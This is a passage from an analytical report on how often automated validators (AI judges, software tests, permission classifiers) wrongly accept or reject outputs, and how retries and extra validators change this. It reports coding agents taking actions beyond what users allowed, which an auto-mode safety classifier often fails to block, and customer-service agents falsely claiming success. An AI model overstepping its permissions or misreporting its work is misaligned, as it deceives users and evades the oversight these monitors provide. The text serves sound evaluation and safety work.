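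A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, did better than the majority vote. After the same repairs, its worst error in estimating the overall share of valid comments was 2.8 points. But it caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Its estimate of the overall share is close because its errors nearly cancel. It wrongly rejects valid comments amounting to about 4% of the total and wrongly accepts invalid ones amounting to about 5%. All 14 judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments, which limits what any voting rule could catch.

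The study's last method, a regression correction, uses the relation between a validator's acceptance rate, its two error rates and the base rate, without trying to improve individual verdicts. With 14 models judging one another's comments, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: the valid share for each model and two error rates for each judge. A program searches for the values that best fit the observations while staying close to any available expert figures. Without expert labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points, because valid comments and lenient judges both produce high acceptance rates. With labels for one model's comments, the method matched the best vote, and with labels for five models' comments, its worst error fell to 1.2 points.

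That last figure comes from tests with only one model left to predict, and labelling five models' comments took an estimated 200 hours. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A support desk could use the correction to estimate how many bad replies it sends, but the correction wouldn't stop any of them.

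### Whether newer judges are still agreeable

The judges in that study date from 2025 or earlier. The clearest 2026 evidence against the pattern comes from law. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, had three newer models check answers to legal research questions against criteria that attorneys had written. Three attorneys checked the same 341 items, and their majority verdict served as the reference label. The paper gives each error as a share of all items. Dividing by the 32.3% of items that failed and the 67.7% that passed gives the rates in the terms used here:

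| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 15% |

These rates are far from 75% and 4%. Only about 110 items failed, so the true rate behind GPT-5.4's 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger because the items come from only 45 answers. Even so, none of these judges accepts most of what it should reject. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but the task was also more tightly specified, because attorneys had broken each question into separate pass-or-fail criteria. Jain's judges had to work out on their own what was wrong with a comment.

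Some of the newest models still tend to accept faulty content. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested validators on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. A panel of AI models that had to choose the better sentence flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flag was correct, the panel accepted 69% of the faulty pairs. Validators that rated each sentence separately missed fewer faulty pairs but raised more false alarms. The best of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did about as well as one human judge but not as well as three.

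The direction of error also varies from model to model. *UDHRBench* (2026) had AI judges look for human rights violations in model responses. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a test of about 250 items, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by being too lenient with all three prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was too lenient in 8 of its 10 errors with a short prompt but in only 5 of 17 with a long one. DeepSeek V4 Pro made one error with the basic prompt and 44 with the long one, 39 of which were too strict. GPT-5.5 made no errors with two of the prompts, so the test was probably too easy to show how well it would judge harder material.

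Developers can unintentionally bias a judge toward acceptance through the examples in its prompt. Many prompts include a few worked examples with their verdicts, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied how many of these were acceptances. When most were, the judge accepted 86.0% of a sample of 200 answers, 29.5 points more than human consensus. People had rejected 43.5% of the answers, so the judge must have accepted at least two thirds of those. Examples that were mostly rejections did not make the judge correspondingly strict, and its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate, although matching rates don't prove that the individual verdicts were right.

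Comparing automated judges can establish a minimum for their combined errors even when nobody has labelled the outputs. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had several models assess how chatbots handled users in crisis. Gemini flagged 9.7% of the crisis turns as failures and Claude flagged 30.8%. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which model is more accurate, but the two disagreed on at least a fifth of the turns, and one of them must be wrong each time.

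It is harder for a judge to tell whether an agent has done what it claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that falsely claim success, such as by announcing a refund that isn't in the database. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 295 records of agents' work. Advani measured how often a judge gave a false claim of success a more suspicious score than a true one. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

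A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark. The judges did even worse on a second benchmark, where the best score was 0.54. That score is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because every agent run in the sample had failed and the score measured whether the judges ranked false claims of success above honest admissions of failure. A judge that correctly marked every task as incomplete would also have scored about 0.5.

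The pattern Jain and colleagues found doesn't hold for AI judges in general. Some newer judges are balanced or too strict, some still accept most bad outputs, and the same model can move from one group to the other when a developer rewrites the prompt.

### Software tests and the people who merge code

Tests aren't swayed by prompts or confident language, but they also make errors. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. That figure covers only the patches the tests accepted, but METR's other figures allow a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. Five models attempted 95 issues each, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. The share that maintainers would merge was about 24 points lower, after an adjustment for the good human patches they rejected. About 32% of the attempts were therefore fit and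 68% unfit. The tests passed about 24 of every 68 unfit attempts, a false acceptance rate of roughly 35%.

The evidence on false rejections is limited. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found that the tests had rejected valid work on one issue. This suggests a false rejection rate of about 5%, but one case is too few to rule out a rate of 20%.

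Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. But they could not run their projects' usual automated checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed tests, which may have made them more lenient. Some of the rejected patches fixed the issue and failed only on code quality, so a team that cared only about working code would measure a lower false acceptance rate with the same tests and patches.

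OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems for false rejections. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved any of them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

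Together with a few miscellaneous faults, these account for the 82 problems, or 59.4%, that the audit found flawed. Even if every problem outside the audit were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Both percentages are shares of problems, not false rejection rates. A test that requires a particular function name rejects only the correct solutions that use a different one, so the audit doesn't contradict METR's finding of one issue in 27.

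A test's false rejection rate also depends on which model wrote the code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled, from a project's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the problem description never explicitly asked for. A model that saw the original fix in training can pass an unfair test that an equally capable model without that exposure would fail. A team that measured the rate with the better-informed model would underestimate how often the tests reject correct code.

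The data company Datacurve has estimated the false acceptance and false rejection rates of the tests in two newer benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

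The reference labels in this audit came from an AI judge. If that judge tended to accept bad patches, it would count some of the tests' correct rejections as errors and miss some of their false acceptances. Even with good tests, a lenient judge would produce the pattern seen in SWE-Bench Pro, with many apparent false rejections and few false acceptances. Leniency probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same method found almost no errors in DeepSWE, and OpenAI's engineers independently judged 34.1% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken. But human labels for even a hundred of the patches would make the two error rates much easier to trust.

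### A classifier that approves an agent's commands

In the auto mode of the coding agent Claude Code, the two-stage judge described earlier, which Anthropic calls a classifier, approves or blocks riskier actions in place of the user. Both stages run the same model on the same input, but the first gives only a one-word answer and the second reasons before answering. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

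In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three sets of actions. The intervals here are calculated from its figures:

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | False rejection | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | False acceptance | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
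| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False acceptance | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The middle row matters most, because it comes from real sessions in which an agent went beyond what its user had allowed. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty in such a small sample is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

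Here p is the observed share, 9/52 or 0.173, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or 9.4% to 29.7%. The classifier may therefore miss one overreaching action in eleven or nearly one in three. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs. Repeated runs on the same 52 actions would add little information about other actions.)

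The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and those may well be harder for a classifier to detect too.

The synthetic set is large enough to give a fairly precise estimate, but for a different danger. A command that sends a password file to an unknown website looks suspicious whatever the user asked for. Deleting a branch of code, however, can be fine or disastrous depending on what the user meant, and the classifier mostly fails by misjudging what the user has permitted. Anthropic tried showing the classifier only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. That version let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

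In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts for routine software infrastructure work, written to be ambiguous about permission. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%).

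Some of these actions never reached the classifier. Among those that did, it accepted 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and rejected 31.9% of the authorised ones. One minus the sum of the two rates, the rough measure of discrimination, is −0.02, so the classifier's verdicts on these tasks had essentially no relation to whether an action was authorised. The same measure was 0.83 on Anthropic's own samples. A different threshold can't explain the gap, because both error rates were higher on these tasks.

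Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and do not see the results as contradictory. That seems right, though the standard for counting an acceptance as false probably matters too. When a prompt leaves the scope open, someone has to decide where the user's permission ends, and that decision affects the count. Neither study estimates how many requests in ordinary use are this ambiguous. If one dangerous action in ten came from such a request, and the classifier missed 81% of those and 17% of the rest, it would miss about 23% overall.

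*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that auto mode has become the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Many users therefore rely on its classifier without having chosen it over approving commands themselves. Anthropic wrote in a March post that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

### Stricter without discriminating better

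Anyone who sets up an automated validator must decide how many planned actions it reviews at once. Reviewing eight together costs less than reviewing each separately, and the added context could plausibly help. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested this with matched pairs, each made up of a correct plan and a copy with one action changed, for example so that it cancelled another customer's order. The software would have carried out every altered action, so a simple format check could not have caught the change.

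Six judges reviewed both versions of the final action, either alone or together with up to seven of the steps before it, none of which the agent had yet carried out. The two settings were an online shop and AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as e-mail and payments. Here are the results for two of the judges, with the false acceptance rate before the slash and the false rejection rate after it:

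| Actions reviewed together | Llama 3.3 70B, shop | Claude Opus 4.8, shop | Claude Opus 4.8, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% / 41.9% | 1.5% / 3.2% | 3.2% / 31.0% |
| 2 | 20.5% / 19.4% | 0% / 19.4% | 0.5% / 62.0% |
| 3 | 10.5% / 54.8% | 0% / 32.3% | 1.6% / 63.5% |
| 5 | 8.5% / 80.6% | 0% / 74.2% | 0.5% / 70.5% |
| 8 | 3.0% / 93.5% | 0% / 100% | 1.6% / 69.5% |

As plans grew longer, Llama's false acceptance rate fell from 23.5% to 3.0%, but it also came to reject almost every correct plan. Its discrimination peaked at 0.60 with two actions and fell to 0.035 with eight. A developer who tested it only on faulty plans would miss this decline and conclude that longer reviews were safer. All six judges discriminated best with one or two actions, and in the shop five of the six rejected every correct plan of eight actions.

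Much of the rise in false rejections came from missing information. If an agent plans to look up an order and then refund it, a judge that reviews both steps in advance can't see what the lookup will return. The judges had instructions not to treat a missing result as an error, but they did so more often as the plans grew longer. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of the earlier steps, Llama's false rejection rate for plans of eight actions in the shop fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Adding meaningless text of similar length made no such difference. Supplying the results helped less in AppWorld, where part of the rise remains unexplained.

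The shop had only 31 correct plans, compared with 200 in AppWorld, so Opus's 3.2% represents one rejected plan, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. The correct plans came from the benchmarks' own solutions. When Llama judged drafts by an AI agent instead, its false rejection rate was about a third as high, though it still rose with length. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to another system, but the rise with length appeared in both settings and for judges from several companies.

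Reviewing one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected 3.2% of correct actions in the shop and 31.0% in AppWorld. An error rate depends on the validator (including its prompt and the information it receives), the workload and the standard applied, so Opus has no single false rejection rate. A reported false acceptance rate of 10% is a reason for a support desk to try a judge, but to find out how many bad replies the judge would let through, the desk has to test it on its own customers' questions, by its own rules for a good reply.

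## What retries and additional validators do to the errors

When a validator rejects an output, many systems have the generator retry until an output passes. Others add one or more validators to catch errors the first misses. Both methods can reduce errors, but usually by less than a simple calculation suggests.

### The limit on what retries can do

Let p be the share of the generator's attempts that are fit, τ the share of fit outputs that the validator accepts, and f the share of unfit outputs that it accepts. (So τ is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and f is the false acceptance rate.) On any attempt, the system releases a fit output with probability pτ and an unfit one with probability f(1 − p). Otherwise it tries again, with the same probabilities as before. Retrying makes it more likely that the system releases something, but it doesn't change the ratio of fit to unfit releases.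 The chance that a released output is fit is

pτ / (pτ + f(1 − p))

however many retries the system allows. If τ is 0.9 and f is 0.3, this comes to 92% for a generator that succeeds 80% of the time and 43% for one that succeeds 20% of the time. An acceptance by this validator triples the odds that an output is fit, whether it comes on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

At the original base rate of 5%, the support desk's validator releases 100 unfit replies a day without retries and leaves 495 customers with no automatic reply. With retries, every customer gets a reply, and about 105 of the 10,000 replies are unfit. Two retries cut the number of customers without a reply to about one. The validator still makes about 100 false rejections a day, but hardly anyone notices them because the customer receives the next attempt.

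Cheap retries are a reason to make the validator stricter. The earlier threshold of 10% was based on a cost of €2 in staff time for each fit reply stopped. If a retry costs two cents, the desk should reject any reply that is noticeably more likely to be unfit than its replacement, which puts the threshold at a little over 1%. Without retries, the strictest of the four settings compared earlier cost €2,730 a day, more than the original setting. With retries, it releases about 30 unfit replies and costs about €575, against about €1,900 for the original setting.

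### Retries on hard questions

These figures assume that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the desk's 500 unfit replies all come from 500 questions that the generator can't answer, perhaps because they concern a product missing from its documentation. If each attempt has a one in five chance of getting past the validator, the desk releases 244 unfit replies when it allows three attempts per question. With unlimited retries, it eventually releases all 500, as many as it would without a validator. For a real desk with these error rates, the number would lie between 105 and 500, depending on how unevenly the generator's failures are spread across questions.

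A model's error rate often varies widely between problems, or between steps of the same problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed public records of AI attempts and validators' verdicts from seven benchmarks. One small model, Llama 3 8B, was correct in an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, found similar unevenness in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, whose error rate varied sharply between the steps of a long calculation.

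*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first stated the limit on retries, for code that has to pass unit tests. The validators were the original tests from the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and much larger test sets determined which programs were actually correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems quickly and kept retrying the hard ones.

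Stroebl and colleagues then counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each accepted wrong program as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing cost nothing. When the loss was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all. Their models are old and the problems simple, so the best limit will be different for other systems. A limit still makes sense, because a question that has already taken several attempts is probably one the generator can't answer.

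A better generator raises p, but it can raise f too. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report more "false positives" for weaker models, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A weak model writes so many wrong programs that they make up more of the accepted ones, even though each is less likely to pass. An organisation that upgrades its generator should therefore remeasure its validator's false acceptance rate.

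Retries can also raise f when the generator is told why its last attempt was rejected, as in Guardrails AI's library. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes 30-round feedback runs with two protein-design models. The designs' scores on an automated check kept improving, but the paper warns that such runs may come to favour designs that score well on the check over designs that are correct.

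### Asking the same judge again

Some systems rerun the check instead of the generator. If a judge has a 20% chance of accepting a particular unfit reply on each run, running it up to three times and stopping at the first acceptance raises that chance to 49%. Rerunning a check is reasonable when it has crashed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every rerun, because otherwise many accepted outputs will have passed by luck and nobody will be able to tell which.

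A majority vote of several validator calls is safer than a single call when most wrong answers fool only a minority of the calls. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third fooled at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote is more likely than a single call to accept such answers.

Let T_k be the share of correct answers that a majority of k calls accepts, and F_k the share of wrong answers. Iyengar proves that, for a given problem, k calls lower the ceiling on retries compared with one call exactly when

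F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

or in other words, when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, one call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. A majority of nine calls accepted 53.4% and 95.5%, so the factors were 1.052 and 1.026. The practical effect was tiny, with the share of problems solved changing by at most 0.3 points, but eight of the nine calls were wasted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. Nine calls there added up to 4.8 points.

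### Two validators and two rules

An organisation that uses two different validators has to decide what to do when their verdicts differ. It can reject an output if either validator rejects it, or accept the output if either accepts it. Doctors face the same choice with pairs of medical tests, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the two rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". A positive result usually signals disease, so believing the positive corresponds to rejecting an output if either validator rejects it.

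Suppose the support desk adds a second validator with the same error rates as its first, 20% for false acceptances and 1% for false rejections, and that their errors are independent. If either validator can reject a reply, an unfit reply must get past both, so the false acceptance rate falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A fit reply must also pass both, so the false rejection rate rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. If one validator's acceptance is enough, the false acceptance rate rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% and the false rejection rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

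Validators with shared blind spots tend to accept the same unfit replies. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas that allow for this by adding a covariance term. For two validators with the same false acceptance rate f and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both accept an unfit reply is

f² + ρ × f(1 − f)

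The same formula gives the chance that both reject a fit reply, with the false rejection rate in place of f. The table shows the false acceptance rate before the slash and the false rejection rate after it:

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if either objects | 4% / 1.99% | 12% / 1.5% | 20% / 1% |
| Accept if either approves | 36% / 0.01% | 28% / 0.5% | 20% / 1% |

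At the desk's costs of €18 per false acceptance and €2 per false rejection, one validator's mistakes cost €1,990 a day without retries. Letting either of two validators reject an output reduces this to about €740 if their errors are independent and about €1,360 if the correlation is 0.5. Accepting an output when either validator approves costs more than using one validator in both cases. That rule would make sense only where stopping a fit output does more harm than releasing an unfit one.

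The strict rule, under which every check must accept, works well with retries, which make up for the additional false rejections it causes. Zhao and colleagues show that under this rule each independent check multiplies by f/τ the odds that a released output is wrong. For the desk, adding a second independent validator reduces the unfit replies released under unlimited retries from 105 a day to 21. If the two validators have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls only to about 64.

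Where no retry is possible, the strict rule can reject many answers. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that checks reasoning step by step. When its developers required both this system and a general AI judge to approve an answer, 95–96% of the approved answers were correct, four or five points more than with either check alone. But the two checks together approved answers to only 42–47% of the problems.

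### How much validators' errors overlap

The correlation between AI judges' errors is usually well above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time.

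A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. On all three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

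More accurate judges do not necessarily have less correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though they come from three different companies. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled its number of effective judges. On this test, the mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%), though it did better on a second test.

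Part of the measured correlation may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, the judges that answer correctly all appear to err together. Suppose 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge made real errors 5% of the time, independently of the others. The judges would seem to be about 92% accurate, with a correlation of about 0.33 between their errors. Nobody has shown that 3% of these labels are wrong, but with judges this accurate, someone should check the labels on the items they all miss before concluding that they share a weakness.

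Intermediate rules, such as a simple majority or the minority veto that Jain and colleagues used, fall between the two extremes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) compared such rules using 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks. Repeated samples from one model made almost the same errors, so a majority vote of three hardly helped. Setting the required number of approvals according to the costs of the two types of error, instead of always using a majority, reduced the total cost by about 13%. Also accounting for error correlations increased the reduction to about 16%. An organisation that knows the costs of its errors can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring correlations.

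### Whether a different model finds more faults

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested having one company's model review another's work, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 (42.7%). Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share found by only 1.3 percentage points.

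A different model found more real faults, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because Song's software matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing words with a Korean answer key, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first set were in English.

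The second model's reviews also brought false alarms. Reviews by models other than Claude produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, or about 3.8 per review, compared with roughly 3.6 for Claude's own. Song attributes 187 of these to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Of those, 136 were objections that a tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because the reviewer was unfamiliar with it. Some of the other unmatched findings may be real errors that nobody planted. Since every document contained errors, the study can't show how often a second model would reject one without errors.

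Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured the damage a reviewer can do when allowed to rewrite the work. On 116 programming problems, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts without running them, fixing 26 and breaking 5 that had worked. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's drafts and broke 13. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own drafts and broke 6, so much of the gain from Claude's review came simply from having a second look. With Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, the pair solved 89.7% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 91.4% that Claude solved alone at about half the cost.

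## Why a wrong verdict is hard to see at runtime

The error rates reported so far come from studies that compared verdicts with reference labels. A running system has no such labels. When the support desk's validator accepts a reply that quotes the wrong refund period, the log records an acceptance, just as it does for a correct reply.

### How an error could come to light

At runtime, the verdict is the system's best available judgment of the output. If the system had a more reliable check that finished in time, it would use that check's result as the verdict. So when the verdict is wrong, the system normally has no better judgment that contradicts it.

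A wrong verdict may come with signs of doubt, such as low confidence or a disagreement between validators. The security system in *Full-Stack Knowledge Graph and LLM Framework for Post-Quantum Cyber Readiness* (2026) sends an item to a person if its AI validator has low confidence or contradicts a rule-based check, or if the item concerns a critical asset. Otherwise, the system accepts the item without review, including when the validators confidently make the same error. Such shared errors are common, as Kohli's panel of judges showed.

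Disagreement also doesn't show which party is wrong, even when one of them is a person. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a system that logs every difference between what an AI proposed and what the reviewer approved. The paper calls this disagreement "a proxy for review outcome, not a measure of correctness". A reviewer who rewrites a good reply to suit their taste produces the same kind of log entry as one who removes a false statement.

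After an unfit output is released, people discover the false acceptance only if somebody notices the harm and traces it back to the output. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of the customers who receive the desk's 100 unfit replies notice the mistake, a quarter of those complain, and the desk traces half of the complaints to the replies that caused them. The desk then learns of five of the 100 false acceptances. Those five are also a biased sample, because a customer who was promised too large a refund has no reason to complain.

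A wrong acceptance is easier to detect in code, since a later test or a crash can expose a bad patch. But a test finds only the faults it covers, and by the time a failure appears, developers may have merged dozens of other changes that could also have caused it.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 AI incidents verifiable from public sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. Of these, 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The share among all incidents is probably higher, because an incident that nobody discovers never reaches a court or a regulator.

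A false rejection is even less likely to be noticed, because the system discards the output. If a retry succeeds or an employee writes the reply instead, the customer never learns that a good draft existed. The main exception is a rejection that somebody can see and contest. For example, a programmer who asked for a file to be deleted will notice when the validator blocks the deletion, and can appeal.

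Occasionally a rejected item continues to exist outside the system, so its later history can be checked. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, recorded the prices of newly launched crypto tokens that kept trading after an automated trading system refused to buy them. Only 49% of the 2,997 rejections had a matching price record, because the tracker started late and kept one record per token. Even a complete record wouldn't show exactly what a purchase would have earned, since buying a token can move its price. A rejected reply to a customer has no later history to check.

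### Three systems with the same rejection count

A manager who can't see the errors can still count the rejections. In the running example, the validator rejects 495 of 10,000 replies a day. Here are two other desks with the same count:

| | Unfit replies | Unfit replies released | Fit replies stopped | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 500 | 100 | 95 | 495 |
| Perfect validator | 495 | 0 | 0 | 495 |
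| Validator that passes every unfit reply and rejects 5% of fit ones | 100 | 100 | 495 | 495 |

The second desk makes no mistakes, while the third makes 595 and is wrong every time it rejects a reply. A dashboard showing only volumes and rejection rates would look the same for all three.

The reason is that the count supplies one equation with three unknowns. With b for the base rate, as before:

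share rejected = b × (1 − false acceptance rate) + (1 − b) × false rejection rate

The manager knows that the validator rejects 4.95% of replies, but not what share of replies are fit or how often the validator is wrong. The rejection rate is consistent with any share of fit replies. If every reply is fit, the validator has a false rejection rate of 4.95%, and if every reply is unfit, it has a false acceptance rate of 95.05%.

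A sudden jump in the count is still worth investigating, because at least one of the three unknowns has probably changed. But a steady count is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the count can stay at 495 rejections a day while the generator gets worse and the validator gets more lenient.

### Reviewing only the rejections

Staff could next read the rejected replies, which are few and already set aside. This would distinguish the three desks, because staff would find 400, 495 and 0 correct rejections respectively.

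Checking only the rejected replies doesn't reveal the false acceptance rate. At the desk in the running example, the staff learn that 400 of the rejected replies were unfit and 95 were fit. They would get the same counts whether the 9,505 accepted replies included no unfit ones (a false acceptance rate of 0%), 100 (20%) or 3,600 (90%).

The false rejection rate is easier to estimate. The desk has at most 9,600 fit replies (the 95 wrongly rejected plus all those accepted), so the rate is at least 0.99%. It stays close to that unless a large share of the accepted replies is unfit.

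Error rates calculated from the reviewed replies alone are misleading, because reviewers see only the replies that the validator rejected. With no accepted replies in the sample, the validator's false acceptance rate appears to be 0% and its false rejection rate 100%. Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. In medicine, it arises because doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose screening test was normal.

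Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers (9%) and wrongly flagged 25 of 60 healthy people (42%). But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Scaling each group up to its full size changes the estimates to 43% of cancers missed and 9% of healthy people wrongly flagged. With the same correction, a validator that had seemed strict and careful would turn out to be lenient.

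*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positive results that are right stays unbiased if the test result alone determined who was checked. For the support desk, this means that 81%, unlike the other figures, is a sound estimate of how often a rejection is correct, provided that the staff read all the rejections or a random selection. If they read only the ones that a colleague has queried, the 81% is unreliable too.

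Bail decisions have the opposite gap. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the outcomes are missing for everyone detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) partly gets around this by using differences in leniency between judges, since lenient judges release some defendants whom strict ones would have detained. A validator with one fixed threshold has no such variation in leniency.

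A support desk can have both gaps at once, with staff reviews covering its rejections and complaints covering its acceptances. Pooling the two records doesn't close either gap. With the five traced complaints from earlier, the desk knows of 405 unfit replies, and the validator accepted five of them. That suggests a false acceptance rate of 1.2%, but the true rate is 20%.

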